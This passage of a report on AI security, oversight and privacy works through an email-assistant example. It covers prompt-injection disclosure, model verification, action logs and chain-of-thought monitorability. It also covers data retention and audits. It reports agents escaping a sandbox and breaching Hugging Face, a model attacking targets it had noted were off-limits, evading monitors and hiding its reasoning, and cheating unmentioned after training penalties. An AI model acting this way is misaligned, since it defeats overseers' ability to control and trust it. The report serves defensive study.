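Suppose a researcher finds that an invoice with a hidden line makes the assistant draft an email containing confidential prices. She should report the exact model version, the full text and how many of her attempts worked, since the same attack may succeed only once in twenty tries. The company can block the outgoing message the same day by changing a rule in the monitor, but the model's supplier may need months to make the model more resistant. If the researcher publishes after the first fix, other companies that use the same model without a monitor will still be vulnerable. An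 AI flaw can need two deadlines and reports to several companies, which ordinary disclosure policies often don't provide for.

The index has separate indicators for a bug bounty that covers the model, a process for reporting flaws, and a policy on legal action against good-faith researchers. Even leading developers differ in what they disclose. For example, Wan and colleagues gave the bug bounty point to OpenAI but not to Anthropic.

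Researchers have reason to care about the policy on legal action. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and that developers have told some researchers to redact their findings. In the United States, the Justice Department has instructed prosecutors since 2022 not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That instruction doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it may not cover someone who tests a model for bias or harmful advice. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. The company can make the same promise for its assistant, provided testers use their own accounts and data.

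### Checking a claim without taking the developer's word

Even an accurate test report is of little use if the supplier tested one model and serves another. Three methods can help detect this.

| Method | What the outsider needs | Main cost | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison | A trusted copy of the advertised model | About ten answers per prompt from each source | The answers look as if they come from that model |
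| Attested evaluation | Protected hardware and an agreed test | 4 to 8 percent less throughput on an H100, plus setting up the test | A known program ran this test on these weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A published commitment to the weights | Up to 15 minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights | These weights produced this answer |

For a statistical comparison, a tester sends the same prompts to the paid service and to a trusted copy. Since models choose words partly at random, she can't expect identical answers, so she compares two collections of answers. Let *k* be the similarity of two answers, such as the share of positions where they have the same character. With *x* and *x*′ standing for answers from the trusted copy and *y* and *y*′ for answers from the service, the test computes

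*d* = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

Suppose answers from the same source agree on 40 percent of positions, and answers from different sources agree on 30 percent. Then *d* = 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2. If both sources ran the same model, *d* would be close to zero. To see whether 0.2 could be due to chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers' source labels and recomputes *d* each time.

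Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a test of this kind in 2024 on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. The cause may have been harmless, such as compression to save money, but a compressed copy can resist attacks much better or worse than the original. The test needs a trusted copy, which doesn't exist for a closed model, although a customer can still compare a service's answers with its earlier ones. Cai and colleagues showed in 2025 that tests based on text alone can miss subtle compression, or a provider that substitutes another model for only some requests. A provider that recognises the test prompts can also pass by sending them to the genuine model.

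An attested evaluation is useful when a developer won't release the weights and an auditor won't release the questions. Both load their secrets into a trusted execution environment, where an agreed program runs the test. The hardware then signs a statement covering the program, the hashes of the weights and questions, and the score. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in 2025. The developer would still need an attestation from the live service showing the same hash of the weights, because otherwise the score would describe a model that the developer may never deploy. The evidence also depends on the hardware's signing key staying secret, which the physical attacks of 2025 put in doubt.

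A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it, and it doesn't rely on special hardware. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. For a given prompt and answer, the supplier then translates the model's arithmetic into a huge set of equations and proves that the committed weights satisfy them all. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM produced such a proof for one pass through a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes and took seconds to check. An ordinary pass takes a fraction of a second, so proving every answer is not feasible for now.

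The company could instead ask for proofs of a random sample, provided the supplier commits to every answer before learning which ones will be checked. If the supplier had used a cheaper model for 10 percent of the answers, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one of them. At 15 minutes each, the 30 proofs would take seven and a half hours.

These methods can establish which model ran, but not whether it is safe. A model with a hidden backdoor could pass all three.

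### What action logs can prove

An action log records the details of each tool request, the monitor's decision and the result. It is fairly strong evidence because ordinary software writes it, so a manipulated model can't leave out a message it sent. If the log also preserves the model's context, an investigator can find the email the assistant read just before sending that message.

Logs also let a developer test new defences on old incidents. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July escape through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew about the incident when it ran this test, so a live case from September is better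 evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured address lookup service, and the system flagged this within 15 minutes. A person began to review the alert three minutes later. Both accounts come from OpenAI.

A log shows much less about why something happened than about what happened. Suppose the assistant leaves an important objection out of a contract summary. The log shows which file it read and what it wrote, but not whether the omission was deliberate or a mistake. OpenAI describes the same difficulty with a model that does badly at safety research, since its actions alone may not show whether it could have done better.

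### Monitorability and GPT-6 Astra

A model's chain of thought, the text in which current models usually work through a problem before answering, can sometimes settle such questions. When the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking tasks, the model often considered in its chain of thought which targets the task allowed, then attacked others anyway. An action log would have shown the attacks but not that the model had considered the limit.

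Monitorability is how well an observer can determine particular things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. To measure it, OpenAI has the model perform a task while a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The question may be whether a hint changed the answer, which steps led to a solution, or whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor detects with the share of innocent cases that it clears. If the two are multiplied, a monitor that detects 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

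OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on September 3, reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes nothing, and the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra, but one that saw both actions and reasoning generally did worse. When OpenAI instructed Astra to hide misconduct, it sometimes evaded the monitors, though much less often when they could also see its actions.

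OpenAI released Astra anyway because, in its alignment tests, the model respected security limits more often than Sol did. Those results are weaker evidence than they look, since Apollo doubted that low rates of misbehaviour meant much in a model that so often suspects it is being tested. OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring beyond some limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it has not said what that limit is.

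### Why written reasoning may not show the computation

A model computes each word by passing long lists of numbers through many layers. Its chain of thought contains only the resulting words, which need not describe everything that influenced the answer. In one set of health questions, OpenAI's testers changed the prompt in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but the model's chain of thought contained what looked like an independent justification. An investigator who read only the chain of thought would have missed the real influence.

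The usual argument for trusting a model's written reasoning is that the model can't solve a hard enough problem without writing down the steps. This argument still has some support, since OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. But models can solve a growing range of problems without written steps. The UK institute measured how long a maths problem, in human working time, a model could solve without writing any reasoning, and found 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra.

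Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Testers asked models to follow arbitrary rules as they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent. When told to think about anything except a history question, Astra described sunlight on a desk and a mug by the window, then answered the question correctly. These tests show that Astra can shape its written reasoning when asked. They don't establish that it disguises its reasoning unprompted, but the text is weaker evidence once a model can shape it.

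Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, they found that better initial training and some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase its control over what it writes. They call their measures of both abilities imperfect proxies.

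Architecture is the most disputed of these causes. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation before writing each word. OpenAI is fairly confident that this doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed were more worried that other developers would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) sees AI that nobody can monitor as a threat to accountability.

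The company can use the email assistant's written reasoning as a lead when investigating an attack. If it includes a reference to an instruction at the bottom of an invoice, investigators know which email to open and can confirm the attack from the log and the saved context. If it includes nothing unusual, they still have to check the messages the model had read. The monitor should never approve a request because the model's reasoning sounds harmless.

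## Where do integrity, confidentiality and transparency conflict?

To investigate an attack, the company needs a copy of what the assistant read, but that copy contains employees' private mail. The model's supplier faces a similar conflict because it wants to detect misuse, but its customers want nobody else to read their data.

### Zero retention and the detection of misuse

Many business customers ask for zero data retention, which means the supplier discards each prompt and answer after processing the request. The supplier can still run a classifier on every request as it arrives, but it can't compare today's requests with last week's.

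In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models and began keeping their prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. Someone using a customer's stolen password may look like an ordinary employee in any single request.

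Customers had good reasons to object. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that when a firm lets another supplier store its data, it has to notify its own customers and change its contracts. Many firms must also follow strict rules about who may see legal papers or drug-safety reports. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that companies such as Microsoft restricted internal use of the new models.

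OpenAI and Anthropic now offer similar compromises. OpenAI described its version, Private Safety Processing, in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November, as reported by Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. For the email assistant, either would work roughly as follows:

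1. The company stores the assistant's prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys.
2. The supplier's software scans them from time to time for suspicious patterns.
3. If the software finds one, the company receives an alert with the details and decides how to respond.
4. The supplier also receives an alert, but its staff can't see the text. OpenAI learns only the category and severity.

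Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* is the source for the fourth step for Anthropic. The table compares the two companies' late-2026 terms for software that uses their models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | Logs for up to 30 days; zero retention for approved customers | Zero retention on request |
| Most capable models | Zero retention available, but OpenAI may withdraw it from a particular customer after written notice | 30 days for Fable and Mythos models; eligible customers may hold the data themselves |
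| Human review | OpenAI may read flagged text if it has withdrawn zero retention to investigate or prevent severe risks | A few approved reviewers may read flagged text, unless the customer chooses fully automated review |
| Exceptions to zero retention | Images that may show child sexual abuse | Flagged sessions, for up to two years; data the law requires it to keep |
| Features without zero retention | Uploaded files, batch jobs, stored conversations | Uploaded files, batch jobs, code execution |

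These terms come from OpenAI's data guide and Anthropic's *API and data retention* and *Covered Models*. Google also offers zero retention for Gemini under specific conditions, according to Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data*. A buyer should therefore ask which features "zero retention" covers and which exceptions apply. Willing suggests also asking about metadata, usage statistics and safety signals.

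Anthropic had called 30-day retention "essential" in a risk report quoted in Business Today's *Zero retention vs data logs*. Yet while building the new system, it let eligible customers use its Fable models for internal work with zero retention. Its real-time classifiers kept running, but the exception suggests that Anthropic could tolerate some loss of detection among customers it had vetted.

The compromise also has gaps. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the company has to staff the alert queue itself. If the person misusing the model also handles the alerts, the only information the supplier has is a category. An attacker who spreads a campaign across several customers may be harder to detect when each customer's data is in a separate store.

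### What classifiers and summaries miss

Under this arrangement, the supplier's staff can't read the stored text, but its software can. Protection would be stronger if both the model and the misuse classifier ran in a trusted execution environment that released only the alert. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing "private inference", which would hide prompts from the company even during processing. In his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's private computing team, argues that attestation can make such limits auditable, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates as challenges.

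Appeals are difficult because serious misuse is rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is part of an attack, and a classifier detects 90 percent of attacks while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of other conversations. Among 10 million conversations, it would detect 90 of the 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alert in 100 would be genuine, and the supplier couldn't read the text to find out which. OpenAI gave few details on false alarms when it previewed its system, according to *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* in The Indian Express. Customers can appeal by sharing the conversation, but they then give up some of the confidentiality they asked for.

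A classifier can also miss a kind of misuse that its developers never considered, and this may go unnoticed if nobody reads the conversations. Aggregate summaries can help. In Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, a model summarises each conversation without personal details. Software groups similar summaries, a model describes each group, and the system discards groups with too few users. Staff then read only the descriptions. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that was producing spam for search engines.

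However, the minimum group size that protects individuals also hides a lone attacker. Summaries are therefore better for discovering new patterns, and classifiers are better for catching individual cases of known ones. Clio also has no mathematical privacy guarantee, so a group's description could reveal something about the people in it.

Some companies avoid the supplier altogether by running open models, a trend Forlini (2026) covers in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*. The model's developer then can't see how the model is used, so the company has to detect all misuse itself.

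### Audit logs and data minimisation

The company also has to decide how much its own logs should contain. A full record, which Darapaneni and colleagues call "decision–action lineage", runs from the source data through retrieval, inference and decision to the action and its effects. It helps investigators, but a thief who copied it would get years of mail sorted by topic and person.

EU data protection law limits personal data to what a purpose requires, but the AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep their logs for at least six months. Products can keep records much longer. Anthropic's compliance service for businesses keeps transcripts of sessions run on users' own machines for six years by default, though it doesn't capture sessions under zero retention.

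A court can also lengthen a short retention period. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that the deletions could destroy evidence. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, or software customers with zero retention, whose text OpenAI did not store.

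OpenAI's general duty to save new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved for the case. In November, the magistrate judge separately ordered it to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The company running the assistant should therefore assume that a court may read anything it stores.

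Three techniques reduce the harm a log can do. The first is redaction: software removes names, account numbers and other sensitive details before it writes an entry. Like the filters for training data, redaction misses some personal details, and it may remove the attacker's address, which could be the best clue. The software can instead replace each address with a code that stays the same across entries, so an investigator can still see that five messages went to the same place.

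An ordinary hash is a poor choice for the code because there are only 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that tries a billion hashes per second can test them all in 10 seconds. The software should include a secret key in the calculation and store that key separately from the log.

The company can also encrypt the text of each entry, using a separate key for each employee and week. The security team can then see the time, tool and monitor's decision, but needs a privacy officer to unlock the text. The company can later delete a key without breaking the chain of hashes that protects the log against tampering, as long as the chain covers the encrypted text. Deleting the only copy of a key also makes the text it encrypted unreadable in every backup.

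Finally, each part of the log can have its own expiry date. The company might keep the text for 30 days and the record of actions for a year. But an attacker's email might plant a false entry in the assistant's memory that has no effect for two months. The text of the email would have expired by then, although the record of actions would still show when the entry arrived and who approved it. When an investigation or lawsuit begins, the company has to suspend expiry for the relevant records.

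### Visible reasoning and protection of the model

A log of the assistant's actions would be more useful if it included the model's full reasoning, but many suppliers don't provide it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and showed users only a model-written summary of the reasoning. Anthropic and Google later began showing summaries too.

One reason developers hide a model's reasoning is that competitors can train their own models on it. In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, and the resulting model beat an early version of o1 on some competition mathematics. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully prevent copying. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges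 with Claude. Some of the prompts were requests for Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer.

Developers also have a safety reason to keep a model's raw reasoning private, because privacy can make the reasoning more useful to their own monitors. If customers could read it, a developer would be tempted to train the model to make it look polite and harmless. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for writing about its plans to cheat could teach it to cheat without mentioning them.

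A customer who sees only a summary of the model's reasoning loses evidence. The summary may include only that the assistant reviewed an invoice, and leave out the hidden instruction that would have led an investigator to the right email. Outside auditors also can't test how well a monitor reads a model's reasoning unless the developer gives them the original reasoning, as OpenAI did for METR.

Encryption offers a partial solution. OpenAI and Anthropic can return the reasoning encrypted. The customer stores it and sends it back with the next request, so the model can continue its work without the supplier keeping a copy. The customer can't read the reasoning, but could save it with its log and negotiate a contract that requires the supplier to decrypt specific items for an independent auditor after an incident.

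### Outside audits and the security of the weights

An audit of the model itself involves a similar choice. Auditors can find more if they can examine the weights, but each additional person with access might leak or steal them.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much access matters for finding a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and asked four teams to discover this objective. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The experiment shows that a competent team can miss a hidden objective when it sees only the model's answers. Four teams are too few to measure the size of the effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the data.

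| Access | What an auditor can find | What an auditor may miss | Risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Harmful answers, leaked secrets, weakness against injections | Triggers nobody guesses; the origin of a behaviour | Little added risk, since customers have the same access |
| Weights and data on the developer's premises | Suspicious internal activity, abilities that return after fine-tuning, the training documents behind a behaviour | Anything the developer withholds | More insiders; theft of weights |
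| Released weights | Everything that tests on the weights can show, repeated by anyone | Causes in the training data, if that stays secret | Loss of control over every copy |

Releasing a model's weights gives the public the best chance to find flaws, but the developer can't withdraw downloaded copies. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. For a model that could seriously help an attacker, audits on the developer's premises are a better compromise than release.

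The developer can reduce the risk by running the auditor's programs on an isolated machine that holds the weights and releasing only results small enough for a person to inspect first. To prevent the developer from choosing flattering conditions, the auditor should select the tests and, as with an attested evaluation, confirm that the live service runs the same weights. A company buying a model for an email assistant rarely has the skill or bargaining power for such an audit, but it can ask for the auditor's report and focus its own effort on testing the assistant with queries.

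### Which conflicts better technology could remove

Some of these conflicts would remain even with perfect technology. A supplier can't learn of misuse without learning something about the conversation. If each alert has one of ten categories and one of four severity levels, there are 40 possible alerts, so each carries at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits. That is much less information than a transcript contains, but it might still reveal that a law firm has a client under investigation for a cyberattack.

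A company can't know in advance which emails a later investigation will need, so deleting any of them might destroy evidence, while keeping them in readable form risks a leak. Similarly, if customers can read a model's reasoning, a competitor posing as a customer can copy it, and once a model's weights are released, they can't be made secret again.

Other conflicts come from the limits of current tools. If private inference becomes fast and reliable, suppliers will need to see less during processing, and secure remote laboratories could replace many visits by auditors. Better planning has already recovered some of the utility lost to label checks. The accuracy lost to differential privacy is only partly due to current tools, because better training could reduce the general loss, but the guarantee would still limit what a model learns from a single record.

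A company can accept a current technical limit for a year and then review it. If the conflict is lasting, the company has to choose which loss to accept, and that choice depends on what the assistant is for.

### The assistant in a hospital and in a public information service

Suppose a hospital gives its staff the email and calendar assistant, which reads mail from patients, searches medical records and books appointments. The hospital's first concern is that patient information reaches only people entitled to it, and its second, almost as important, is that messages about treatment are accurate.

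In the United States, a supplier that handles patient data for a hospital must sign an agreement under the health privacy law HIPAA. Zero retention doesn't replace this agreement. For example, Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages can run under zero retention, but the health agreement doesn't cover it. OpenAI excludes live web search from its health agreement, though an offline version can qualify. The hospital therefore has to check every feature separately.

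A set format can limit a quarantined model's answers, but Anthropic caches the format's definition without the protections it gives to messages, so the definition must not contain patient details. For example, it can safely include a general field such as "urgent: yes or no", but not a field named after a patient and her illness.

Suppose a city uses the same kind of assistant to answer residents' questions about rubbish collection, permits and public events. The assistant can search only published documents, so an injected instruction can't make it reveal a confidential file. The city mainly cares that the answers are correct and that residents can check them.

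The city can run an open model and publish the exact version, the standing instructions, the rules for sending mail and a hash of every document in the index. Attackers can then practise on an exact copy, but the city accepts this risk because the live assistant can do little. It can reply only to the address that wrote in, and only after the software has authenticated the sender's domain. It also starts each enquiry with a fresh context. A stranger who manipulates it can therefore mostly change only the answer he receives, although he could publish that answer to embarrass the city.

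Residents may still describe an illness or a debt in their questions. The city should therefore delete their messages after a short time and publish only the number of questions on each topic, leaving out topics that few people asked about.

| | Hospital | Public information service |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes first | Patient data goes only to people entitled to it | Every answer cites a published document that residents can check |
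| Model | Rented under a health agreement, with customer-held monitoring data if the agreement allows it | Open model on the city's own machines |
| Sending | A staff member approves the recipient and text of each outside message | Automatic replies to the sender; uncertain cases go to staff |
| Log | Full record of actions; encrypted text that needs two people to unlock | Public counts by topic; messages expire after 30 days |
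| Reasoning | Summary for staff; encrypted original kept for investigators | Full text available to the city's staff and auditors |
| Outside audit | Vetted auditors, using invented patient records | Anyone can test a copy |
| Gives up | Live web search, some automation, public scrutiny of real cases | Answers about personal cases, possibly the strongest models, secrecy of its defences |
| Residual risk it accepts | The supplier may keep a flagged message; a tired employee may approve a bad one | Attackers can rehearse; a wrong answer may reach residents before staff correct it |

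Flagged messages are a realistic risk for the hospital, because a doctor's question about a lethal dose may resemble a poisoner's. The hospital could send toxicology questions to a model on its own machines, but it would then have to maintain a second system. If the city later lets its assistant look up a resident's permit application, the assistant would combine strangers' mail, private data and the power to send replies, so the city would need the hospital's controls for that part of the service.
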